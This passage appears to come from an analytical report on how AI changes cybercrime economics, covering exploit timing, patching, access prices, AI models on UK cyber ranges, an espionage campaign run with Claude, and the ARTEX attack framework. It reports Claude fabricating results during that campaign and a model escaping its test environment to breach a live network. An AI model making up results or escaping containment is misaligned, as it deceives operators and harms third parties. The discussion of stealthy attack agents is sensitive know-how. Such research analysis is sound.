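Finding a new software flaw takes original research, while using a known one may take only a published exploit and a search for organisations that haven't installed the fix. AI could help with both, but a shortage of new flaws limits only the attackers who need them.

By one well-known measure, zero-days appear to be the norm. Google estimates that the average time from the release of a fix to the first known exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and about −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In *M-Trends 2026*, the blog post announcing Mandiant's report, Kutscher (2026) takes the negative figure to mean that exploitation routinely begins before a fix exists.

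But the average can be negative even when most exploitation comes after the fix. Suppose attackers start using three flaws 70 days before the fix and seven others 20 days after it. The average is −7 days, yet a company that installed each fix within two weeks would have been safe from attacks on seven of the ten flaws.

In *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), the security company VulnCheck lists 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. Attackers had used 29% of them on or before the day of public disclosure, up from 24% in 2024. The share fell to 23% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's next study, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026).

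These are percentages of flaws, not of victims. Attackers might use a zero-day against three organisations before disclosure and 3,000 afterwards. For example, Mandiant tracked at least four groups that had probably exploited a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver business software before the fix came out, and six more that exploited it later.

Garrity also found that the median time from disclosure to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers may be getting faster, perhaps with help from AI, but a sharp rise in newly disclosed flaws could also have lowered the median by itself. If more of the flaws available to attackers are recent, more of the ones they start exploiting will be too, and the time since disclosure will be short for those flaws.

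### How long known flaws stay open

Defenders fixed a smaller share of known exploited flaws in 2025, and took longer to do it. Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. They fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before, left 16% untouched, and fixed the rest on only some machines. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

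Defenders had more flaws to fix, so this doesn't mean that they worked less. The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11. In a larger dataset that counts each detection of a flaw separately, the total grew from 296 million to 527 million in a year, and the share still open after four weeks rose from 27% to 35%. Defenders therefore closed about 59% more detections within four weeks than they had the year before.

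Defenders may be close to the limit of how fast they can fix flaws. In every year Verizon studied, 60% to 70% of the flaws were still open after a week. Garrity notes that the US government now recommends fixing some of the most dangerous flaws within three days.

By a rough calculation, an organisation's exposure nearly doubled in a year. If 16 flaws appear over a year and each stays open for 43 days, the average number open at any moment is 16 × 43 ÷ 365, or about 1.9. The previous year's figures, 11 flaws and 32 days, give about 1.0. The estimate is imprecise because it multiplies medians. Counting flaws that nobody ever fixes would raise it, and excluding flaws on machines that outsiders can't reach would lower it.

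A criminal who doesn't mind which company he attacks can search thousands of organisations like this one, so he has little reason to buy or develop a zero-day. But if an attacker wants one particular company, its one or two open flaws may be useless to him.

The flaws attackers use most are often old. Verizon examined 991 flaws on the government's list that attackers had targeted in the past 12 months. Nearly half were under attack almost every day, and 80% of these dated from before 2024, so organisations had had about two years to install a fix.

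Attackers also leave many ready-made exploits unused. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 21,667 newly disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026. About 4,100 of them (19%) already had public or working exploit code, but the report recorded attacks on only 239 flaws in the same period. Bettini (2026) reports that just 1% of vulnerabilities in 2025 were confirmed as exploited. Many of the unused exploits may be of little use to attackers, because they are unreliable or work only on software that hardly anyone runs.

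Verizon offers another explanation for the surplus, that attackers can work on only so many flaws at once because they have to develop exploits and keep searching the internet for vulnerable machines. Its model of six years of attacks fits this. Once a flaw has gone 30 days without an attack, the chance of another soon afterwards has roughly halved, and after about a year without one it is close to that of a flaw nobody has ever exploited. If Verizon is right, attackers are short of labour rather than flaws, and AI could help them by automating the searching and exploit writing.

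### Who needs new flaws

Spies often need zero-days because they can't move on to an easier victim. One espionage group linked to China used two zero-days in the same remote-access product within three months, according to reports by Mandiant and Help Net Security. But spies also use known flaws. Several suspected Chinese groups were among those that exploited the SAP flaw after the fix came out.

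Some thieves also depend on new flaws. In August 2025, attackers began stealing documents through a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run finances and operations. Extortion emails followed in September under the long-running Cl0p brand. Mandiant links the campaign to a group it suspects of a similar mass theft through the Cleo file-transfer software in late 2024. A zero-day suits mass theft because no customer can have installed the fix.

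Most ransomware attacks don't depend on such discoveries. Qilin and Akira had the most leak-site claims in 2025. Mandiant describes one group that deployed Akira's ransomware after exploiting known flaws in network devices, and another that deployed Qilin's after using stolen or guessed passwords.

### What AI-assisted discovery has changed

AI has made new flaws much cheaper to find. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, seven automated systems searched more than 54 million lines of code. Atkinson reports in *Security Stagflation* that they found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 per completed task. Atkinson adds that Anthropic's 2026 model Mythos can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack.

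If zero-days are easier to find, a spy agency can more easily replace those that defenders discover and fix, so it can use them against less important targets. A group like the one behind the Oracle thefts could run more campaigns if the months between them are spent searching for a suitable flaw. If its staff spend those months dealing with victims, another flaw will help little.

Up to mid-2026, the discovery of more flaws had not led to a similar increase in attacks. Garrity reports that the number of newly disclosed flaws rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of newly exploited ones rose by 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of disclosure, in line with 2024 and 2025.

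So the number of registered flaws grew much faster than their exploitation, though the 45% probably overstates the increase in discoveries. Atkinson notes that some of the growth came from registering a backlog of older flaws, and Flashpoint counted an increase of only 8%. Exploitation can also come months after disclosure, so attackers may still exploit some of these flaws.

Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. Only one of the 14 came from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find weaknesses so that developers can fix them. The project had reported 23,019 findings, of which 126 had become published flaws. Garrity concludes that the evidence so far does not justify the hype about AI-assisted discovery.

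We can learn little from these numbers about the flaws criminals find themselves, because a criminal who found one with AI wouldn't publish it. It would appear later as a zero-day, if anyone noticed the attack. VulnCheck's figures imply that in 2025 attackers used about 256 flaws on or before the day they were disclosed, an average of 128 per half-year, compared with about 116 in the first half of 2026. So known zero-days didn't surge, although defenders may have missed the best-hidden attacks.

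The figures stop in June, but the NCSC found no new weaknesses behind the autumn's AI-assisted attacks either.

The patch wave that the NCSC predicted could also help criminals indirectly, by overloading defenders. When Anthropic first reported on Project Glasswing, developers had fixed under 1% of the flaws the project had found. FIRST, an international association of security teams, expects about 66,000 newly disclosed flaws in 2026. But Atkinson points out that only about 7% of the year's disclosures meet FIRST's test for likely exploitation, so the urgent workload has hardly grown.

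That helps only organisations that can pick out the urgent 7%. Others may take longer to fix the flaws that matter, which would help ordinary criminals get in even if they never used AI.

### The price of a foothold

The average price of a foothold fell to $439 in early 2026, which suggests that access isn't scarce. Verizon reports higher typical prices, about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. Those prices come from a different set of offers and don't show a trend, so they don't contradict the fall.

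Even $1,300 is small compared with a ransom. If only one foothold in 20 led to a payment, a gang would spend $26,000 on access for each victim who paid. That is about a sixth of the $150,000 median payment among Coveware's clients in the second quarter of 2026.

Gangs seem to be using more footholds gained by other groups while paying less for those on sale, which suggests that supply has grown rather than that demand has fallen. Mandiant saw one group pass access to another in 9% of its investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022, as Help Net Security reports. Among its ransomware cases, the share that began with another group's foothold doubled in a year, from 15% to 30%. This evidence is indirect, because a share of one company's investigations doesn't measure the total number of footholds.

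The prices may also leave out the best access. Specialists in breaking in now often install a partner's malware themselves, so the handover can take seconds and they no longer need to advertise on a forum. If good access goes straight to partners, the average price could fall simply because the access left for sale is worse.

Brokers can keep selling access through a flaw for years after it is disclosed. Verizon found them offering access through two well-known sets of flaws in Microsoft's email servers, mostly two to three years after disclosure.

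### Leaked passwords and later ransomware

Passwords leak in large numbers, often through infostealers, which are malicious programs that copy the logins saved on a computer. Verizon compared ransomware victims with records of password leaks and found that 73% had at least one leak within the year. Half of those had a leak in the 95 days before a ransomware gang publicly named them. Verizon describes this as a pipeline from infostealers to ransomware.

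The timing is weak evidence for a pipeline, because leaks are common. The small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, and the large ones about 20. If seven leaks fell on random days of the year, the chance of at least one falling within a given 95-day period would be about 88%. Real leaks may come in clusters, which would lower that figure, but chance alone could easily produce the 50% that Verizon found.

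To show that leaks lead to ransomware, researchers would have to compare victims with similar organisations that gangs didn't attack. They would also need the date of each break-in. Gangs usually name victims some time after getting in, so a few of the leaks may have happened after the attack began.

There is better evidence that attackers have more stolen passwords than they use, since an organisation can suffer 20 leaks in a year without facing 20 attacks. But many of these passwords may be useless, especially where users also have to confirm a login on another device. However, in one set of cloud records, Verizon found that 37% of organisations had an administrator account without this protection.

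### How much of the rise in exploitation AI can explain

Verizon says in its press release that attackers are using AI to exploit known flaws in hours instead of months. But Verizon's data end in October 2025, so the models that began finding large numbers of flaws in 2026 can't have caused the rise from 20% to 31%.

Earlier models may have helped attackers get in. Verizon analyzed Anthropic's records and found that 32% of the techniques for getting in that users asked Claude to help with involved exploiting flaws. But nobody knows how many of those requests led to a breach, or how many of the attackers would have succeeded without AI.

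Slower patching could account for the whole 55% rise in the share of breaches that began with an exploit. By the rough calculation above, the number of known exploited vulnerabilities left unpatched at a typical organisation nearly doubled. Help Net Security also attributes the rise to slow and incomplete patching rather than to AI-assisted research by attackers.

Verizon also changed how it gathers data, collecting more records in bulk from large, publicly known extortion and espionage campaigns. A single campaign can greatly change the share of breaches that began with an exploit. For example, if 200 of 1,000 breaches began that way, adding 160 victims of one mass exploitation campaign would raise the share from 20% to 31%. Verizon doesn't say how much of the actual rise came from this change.

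Mandiant's data also counts against AI as the main cause, because exploits have been the most common entry method in its investigations since 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". AI probably explains only a small part of the rise in Verizon's data, and possibly none.

The next editions of these annual reports, due in 2027, should show whether entry routes changed in 2026. For now, the best figures for 2026 count exploited flaws rather than breaches. A third of the flaws VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of the year were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and many of those flaws were in WordPress add-ons. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how gangs get into company networks.

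### Deceiving people by email and phone

Chatbots have let criminals write fluent emails in almost any language since late 2022. Yet the share of Mandiant's intrusions that began with email phishing has fallen every year since, and phishing's share in Verizon's data has barely changed. Over the same period, the share of malicious emails containing AI-assisted text doubled, according to earlier Verizon research. Verizon suggests that AI helps less experienced groups write to a basic standard, but this may not be enough to deceive more people.

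These shares don't directly measure success, because phishing could work as well as ever and still make up a smaller share of intrusions if exploits became more common. Kutscher attributes part of the decline to better automated defences, which can stop a well-written email before anyone reads it.

Simulated attacks give a more direct measure. Companies test their staff by sending harmless phishing messages and recording how many people click. Verizon found a median click rate of 1.4% across 8,395 email campaigns and about 2% for campaigns using text messages or phone calls. Its widely repeated claim that phone-based attacks are 40% more successful comes from this comparison. But Verizon analysed only 35 phone-based campaigns, and it didn't compare messages written by AI with those written by people.

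Small differences in click rates matter little to an attacker who can email a whole company. If each of 100 employees has a 1.4% chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click is 76%. At 2%, it is 87%. Once an attacker can expect a click, the harder parts are getting the message past the filters and turning the click into access, and better writing helps little with either.

By contrast, each phone call takes a person's time. In 2025, one group called company help desks, posing as employees who needed their passwords reset. Another persuaded staff to give it access to their employers' cloud data, and the victims later received extortion demands. Mandiant notes that automated defences are much less effective against live conversations than against email.

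Suppose a call takes ten minutes and 2% of calls succeed. Each success then takes 50 calls on average, or more than eight hours. An AI that could hold the conversation as well as a human caller would remove most of that labour and make voice phishing a scalable attack in Herley's sense. Gressel and colleagues' experiment suggests that AI can win people's trust over a week of text messages, but a caller who wants a help desk to reset a password must pass an identity check in a single call.

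## Working inside a network without being caught

An attacker who has just broken in usually controls one machine or one employee's account, which is rarely enough to extort a company. The attacker still has to learn the network's layout, gain administrator privileges, spread to other machines, find data worth stealing and disable the backups. Every network is different, and a mistake can set off an alarm. If gangs are short of skilled labour, the shortage should be visible at this stage.

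Ransomware attackers also have more to do inside a network than they used to. In 2025, Mandiant saw ransomware gangs systematically attack backups, login systems and the platforms on which companies run many virtual servers at once. A company that can restore its servers in a day has little reason to pay for a decryption key, so an affiliate who skips this work may earn nothing.

### Were skilled operators scarce?

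In most ransomware groups, a core team writes the software and runs the leak site, while affiliates do the work inside networks for a share of the ransom. US agencies thought that Conti, one of the largest groups until it broke up in 2022, probably paid the people who deployed its ransomware a wage instead. In 2021 an affiliate leaked the manuals Conti gave its recruits and complained of receiving only $1,500. The next year, after Conti backed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a researcher leaked its internal chats. Brian Krebs estimated from them that the payroll varied between 65 and more than 100 people.

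The manuals and the modest pay suggest that Conti had turned much of the work inside networks into a routine that ordinary technicians could learn. But a gang has little reason to write training manuals if it can easily hire skilled people, and the job advertisements that Murphy and Stone cite required considerable knowledge. Conti probably got around a shortage of experts by training beginners, whom it then had to manage and pay.

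LockBit, the most active ransomware group of 2022 and 2023, had plenty of willing criminals, but nearly three-fifths of them apparently never earned anything. Britain's National Crime Agency took over the group's systems in February 2024 and identified 194 affiliates. Of these, 148 had built an attack with LockBit's software, 119 had negotiated with a victim, and at most 80 had received a ransom. Some of those who earned nothing may have failed inside a network, but others may never have got into one, may have joined too recently or may have had victims who refused to negotiate.

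The agency also counted more than 7,000 attacks built between June 2022 and February 2024, or about 47 for each of the 148 affiliates. That averages one every 13 days per affiliate, which is consistent with each victim taking a person days of work. But affiliates didn't launch every attack they built, and some built far more than others.

The price test also suggests that operators are harder to find than software, because ransomware groups have offered affiliates a growing share of each ransom. GandCrab, which appeared in 2018, offered most affiliates 60%. LockBit offered 80%, and RansomHub, which launched in 2024, offered 90%. But the code of several groups, including Conti and LockBit, had leaked by 2024, and free software would also have reduced the share a group could demand.

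### The 22-second handover

The median handover time between groups in Mandiant's cases fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, but this doesn't necessarily mean that AI has already relieved this shortage.

Closer partnerships between attackers can explain the fall in handover time without AI. A broker who sells access to a network on a forum has to advertise it, agree a price and pass on the details. Mandiant describes groups that instead install a partner's malware during the break-in. These groups have already agreed terms, so an ordinary script can complete the handover in seconds.

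A modest change in how groups trade can also change the median a lot. Suppose four out of ten handovers take 20 seconds because partners arranged them in advance, and the other six take ten hours because the seller has to find a buyer. The median is ten hours. If two of those six sales become partnerships, the median drops to 20 seconds, even though selling a foothold still takes ten hours.

In any case, the figure is weak evidence about labour, because the foothold may still sit unused for weeks until an operator is free. Mandiant advises defenders to act during that time, because a routine malware alert may be the only warning before a person starts work on the network, and removing one infected machine is much easier than recovering from what follows.

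### AI on practice networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has AI models attack them to test their abilities. One range, The Last Ones, starts after the attacker has gained a foothold, so it tests much the same work that an affiliate does. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them.

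Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

An attempt by an AI model costs little compared with skilled labour. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length attempt at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are Chinese models that anyone can download. At the $25 an hour used in the earlier example, twenty hours of a criminal's time would cost $500.

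The model with the lowest cost per attempt isn't necessarily the one with the lowest cost per success. If an $85 attempt worked three times in ten, each success would cost about $283, whereas a $1.19 attempt that always stalls achieves nothing on its own. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as an Anthropic model released seven months earlier, and GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps. A gang could still use such a model for the easy steps and have a person do the rest.

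AISI estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, a downloadable model would have matched the April 2026 version of Mythos Preview between August and November. But AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had improved unusually sharply on earlier models.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive research. The range has strong security controls and no planted route for an attacker to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026)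 adds the number of runs for the newest.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's headline presumably refers to a fast run. Even the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra is well under half the $439 average price of a foothold, so a gang could spend less on the AI to take over a well-protected network than on getting into it.

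Some of the test conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models ran with their safeguards disabled, so ordinary customers would not get the same help. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI intended. The simulated company was small and used no cloud services, unlike most real ones. But AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

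The tests did not include a security team, which is their most important omission for a gang. Zero Energy ran automatic protection on its machines, but nobody investigated alerts or tried to expel the intruder. The tests therefore show that AI can do the technical work of taking control, but not whether it can do so while people are looking for it.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attack agent took full control in every practice network tested, including military-grade exercises with more than 20 machines, although its success rate varied from 41% to 100%. The researchers then added AI defenders that monitor the network, strengthen it and respond during the attack. They point out that a better model can help both attackers and defenders, so higher attack scores on an undefended range may overstate the attackers' advantage.

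Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also broke into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed logins, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July a model escaped its test environment, found new flaws and broke into another organisation's live network. The consultancy sells security services to governments and urges them to spend more on AI for attack and defence, but the incident does show that models can carry out such attacks outside simulations.

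A gang that is short of labour could gain a lot from AI. The gang in the earlier example had 4,000 working hours a year and spent 200 on each victim, 120 of them inside the network. If AI did the network work and a person supervised it for five hours, each victim would take 85 hours. The gang could then handle 47 victims a year instead of 20, using almost all of its 50 footholds, and negotiation would take up 59% of its staff's time.

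### The espionage campaign run with Claude

A real campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 had already split the work between people and AI. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude. Claude then looked for weaknesses, tested stolen logins, explored networks and sorted the data it found. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion.

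The attackers succeeded in only a small number of cases. Claude also made up results, reporting logins that didn't work and presenting public information as secret. Checking such claims takes labour, and when AI does most of the work, even a little checking greatly reduces how many extra operations the same staff can run. If people do 10% of the original work and checking adds another 10%, they can run five times as many operations as before, instead of ten times as many.

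The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate of the share of the work Claude did, not of the hours it saved. There is no comparable campaign by people alone, so nobody can tell whether the group would have broken into more or fewer of the 30 organisations without Claude. But the campaign gives the labour view some support, because a well-resourced state group that could presumably hire experts still chose to give most of the work to AI.

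Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, banned the accounts and told the affected organisations. Attackers who use a model on a supplier's servers risk being caught this way, because the supplier can see their requests. Conventional hacking tools don't carry that risk, and neither do models that attackers download and run themselves.

### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

ARTEX is an attack framework in which the user states a goal in plain language and AI agents carry out the steps. A Chinese security engineer published it on GitHub in the summer of 2026. He presented it as a tool for penetration testing, in which organisations hire people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. It works with almost any model, so no single model supplier can stop people from using it. The FBI found that attackers mostly ran it with cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's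 (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*).

Attackers had begun using it by August. The FBI's alert of 13 November described campaigns against banks, governments, energy companies, hospitals and others, and stated that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. That would be fast even for an expert, but the figure describes only the quickest cases. If five intrusions out of 100 took under three hours and the other 95 took a week or failed, the statement would still be true. An extortionist who has privileged access also still has to deal with the data and the backups.

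The FBI also warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. This seems to conflict with the NCSC's view that the tools inside such frameworks offer a typical attacker nothing new. Both can be right if the tools are old but the framework saves attackers the work of choosing them, reading their output and deciding what to try next.

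#### Attacks that investigators have linked to ARTEX

The best-documented case is the attack on the European Commission, which detected the first signs on 22 October. The attack disrupted its personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. A spokesman described an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but didn't name the tool (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). POLITICO reported that the EU's own cyber response team had identified the tool as ARTEX.

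The case is weak evidence of what AI adds to crime for profit. The Commission knew of no ransom demand and had found no sign of a broad breach of staff data. It had also taken several services offline to protect them, and that precaution may have caused part of the disruption.

Other reports link ARTEX to attacks on financial institutions in South Korea and Japan. Microsoft said hackers backed by the Chinese state used it against ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Amazon described groups that used ARTEX to steal logins for AI models, then ran it on the stolen accounts to find more logins, so their victims paid for the AI. An FBI official told ABC News that ARTEX had no apparent connection to several large American computer outages that November (*Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions*, 2026).

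On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to similar frameworks. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes a shift towards "largely automated" attacks ("super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI). People still pick the targets and supervise the work, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of the warning and its news coverage. The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that same week it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators.

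#### Exposed copies and breach reports

The larger numbers in circulation count copies of the tool. The security company Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. ThreatRoundup cites a later count of 8,427, based on data collected between June and late November. About 90% of these first appeared after the developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, so the removal came too late to stop it spreading.

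Neither number measures attacks. Some of the copies belong to researchers and companies testing their own defences, and an attacker can hide a control panel or run many attacks from one. If 8,000 people install a free tool out of curiosity and 50 use it for crime, most of the panels counted will belong to people who were only curious.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. AI may have played a part in many of the breaches reported in October, but the reports don't show how many involved ARTEX. One break-in at a shared supplier can also lead many companies to report a breach.

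#### What the timing suggests

Martin reports that the surge in newly found flaws had not led to a comparable rise in attacks by 22 September 2026. The NCSC later dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to that month, soon after ARTEX came out.

This order of events suggests that attackers were limited more by the labour of exploiting flaws than by a lack of ways in, and that more flaws made little difference until exploiting them took less work. The NCSC found no new weaknesses behind the autumn attacks, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that attackers needed a few months to start using the newly found flaws. But this is only one episode, and better models became available during the same months.

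Much of the labour that the frameworks saved may also have been in breaking into networks rather than working inside them. The activity the FBI linked to suspicious addresses was mostly mapping internet-facing systems and testing logins. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that some attacks caused downtime, while others left a foothold for an agent or a person to use later. If many of those footholds still need a person to use them, the shortage of operators has only moved to a later stage of the attack.

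### How often defenders catch intruders

Faster work inside a network is of little use if defenders throw the attacker out first. Mandiant's median dwell time, the time an intruder goes undetected, was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, but in espionage cases it was 122 days. Intrusions with one stealthy program, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations keep their system logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they may have lost the evidence of how it got in.

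Mandiant also records who first noticed each intrusion.

| Who noticed first | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker announced it | 14% | 44% |

In 44% of the ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion when the gang chose to reveal it, so detection did not limit those gangs. It may not have limited some of the others either, since staff can notice an intruder too late, for instance when servers stop working.

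These cases leave out many intrusions that were detected early, since a company that quickly removes one infected laptop has little reason to hire Mandiant. If security teams stop 90 intrusions for every 10 that reach an investigator, detection severely limits gangs, even though it seems to fail in much of Mandiant's data.

Victims detected 52% of all intrusions themselves, up from 43% in 2024, which suggests that monitoring had improved before the frameworks spread. A further rise in 2026 would be harder to interpret, because either better monitoring or noisier attackers could cause it.

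### Can speed make up for noise?

Agentic attack frameworks are fast, but the NCSC also finds them noisy and easy to detect. The FBI agrees that ARTEX sets off defenders' sensors, and adds that it works too fast for them to keep up easily. A simple model shows when the speed is worth the noise. If defenders need *D* hours on average to find and remove an intruder, and are equally likely to do so in any hour, the chance of finishing a job that takes *T* hours is

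chance of finishing = e^(−*T*/*D*)

Suppose a careful human operator needs 72 hours to finish, and defenders take 240 hours on average to remove one. The operator finishes before being removed 74% of the time. A framework needs three hours, so it is 24 times as fast.

| How much likelier defenders are to remove the framework in any hour | Chance it finishes |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 88% |
| 24 times | 74% |
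| 100 times | 29% |

Speed makes up for noise if the tool gains more from being faster than it loses from being easier to detect. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether this is true of ARTEX.

The model also ignores the time defenders take to respond, and the value of speed to an attacker depends heavily on that time. If somebody has to read the alert, decide that it is serious and cut off the machine, and this takes four hours, a three-hour attack succeeds however many alerts it triggers. If software cuts off the machine within five minutes of an alert, the attacker has to avoid triggering one at all.

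For this reason, the FBI wants organisations to revoke stolen logins and isolate affected systems automatically, and to have staff review the decision afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). But a system that reacts to every false alarm will also lock out employees and interrupt business. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on. Defenders risk more from a mistake because it may close a hospital's booking system, whereas an attacker loses only one attempt.

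Noise also harms some attackers more than others. A gang that tries 1,000 companies and gets caught at 950 of them still has 50 victims, and each failure may have cost it a few hundred dollars or less. A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry can't switch to another target, and getting caught warns the ministry. Noisy frameworks therefore suit criminals who will accept any victim, though Chinese state-backed hackers have used ARTEX too.

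Mass attacks leave traces that defenders can share. The FBI published 102 internet addresses linked to AI-assisted attacks, along with signs such as the word "artex" in file names and in the labels that programs send to a server. Attackers can easily change these labels, and the FBI warns that some already disguise them. Rapid bursts of activity and instant changes after a failed request are harder to hide, because removing them would make the attack much slower.

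### What quieter tools would change

The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be designed primarily for stealth. There is clearly demand for this, since 84% of the accounts in Anthropic's study had been used to seek help with evading defences. AISI's tests can't show how close such frameworks are to existing, because the test ranges don't penalise a model for setting off alerts. AISI plans to add active defences to the ranges.

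An agent would have to work slowly to avoid detection, but this need not be expensive, because an agent that takes one step a day uses few tokens while it waits. It can also resume without losing its place. A human operator can leave a network alone for a week too, but has to remember each network and return to it, which limits how many one person can manage. If a person could manage ten networks at that pace and an AI system could manage 1,000, attackers would no longer have to reserve stealth for their best targets.

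Spies would gain the most from cheap agents that can stay hidden in a network for months. They already do this themselves, but agents would let them do it in organisations that don't currently justify an expert's time. Ransomware gangs would gain less, because many already finish before anyone notices. However, they could quietly prepare attacks on dozens of victims and encrypt their systems on the same day, when investigators and recovery firms would have too few people to help everyone.

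Quieter tools would also weaken the evidence. The frameworks of autumn 2026 were easy to notice, which is partly why the NCSC and the FBI could describe them within months. An agent that behaves like a patient human intruder would leave much the same traces as a human, and the dwell-time figures would include its intrusions only after someone found them.

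## Making victims pay

A gang that controls a company's network and holds copies of its files earns nothing until the company pays. In 2025, the number of victims that gangs claimed on leak sites rose by 50% from the year before, to nearly 8,000, but the ransom payments that Chainalysis traced fell by 8%, to $820 million.

That is about $102,500 per claimed victim, down 39% from $167,000 in 2024. If Chainalysis identifies enough late payments to raise the total to $900 million, the fall will be about a third. If gangs had only lacked ways into networks, 50% more victims should have brought in about 50% more money. Flat takings fit the view that the difficulty of getting paid is what limits gangs' income, but the figure has several weaknesses.

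### How far takings per victim fell

Some of the extra claims may be false. The incident-response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied names from other groups' sites. But for false claims to explain the whole fall, about 3,100 of the 8,000 names would have to be false, even if every name in 2024 was real.

Chainalysis may also be missing more payments now that the trade has split into as many as 85 active groups. But the 2025 total would have to be $1.34 billion to match the 2024 takings per victim. That is over $500 million more than Chainalysis has found, and the company raised its estimate for 2024 by only $79 million in a year.

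A shift to smaller victims could explain more. Corsin Camichel founded eCrime.ch, which supplied the count of claims. He sees fewer large intrusions and more attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which gangs expect to pay faster. A gang that replaces one large victim with three small ones can earn less per victim even if victims are just as willing to pay as before.

The most serious weakness is that leak sites mostly list victims who refuse to pay, so a falling payment rate inflates the number of claims. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports Chainalysis's payment rates, which were 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. If gangs listed every victim who refused and none who paid, those rates would imply that attacks fell by a quarter, from about 14,700 in 2024 to about 11,200 in 2025, and that takings per attack rose by a fifth.

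The payment rate changed much less in Coveware's cases. According to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), the quarterly rate averaged about 30% in 2024 and 24% in 2025. Those rates imply that attacks rose by 38% and takings per attack fell by a third, or by about 27% if total takings for 2025 reach $900 million.

Coveware's rates are probably the better guide to attacks on companies. Chainalysis's median payment in 2024 was only $12,738, which suggests its data included many small payments from victims who would never have appeared on a leak site. Revenue per attack therefore probably fell, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

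### Why the payment rates and medians disagree

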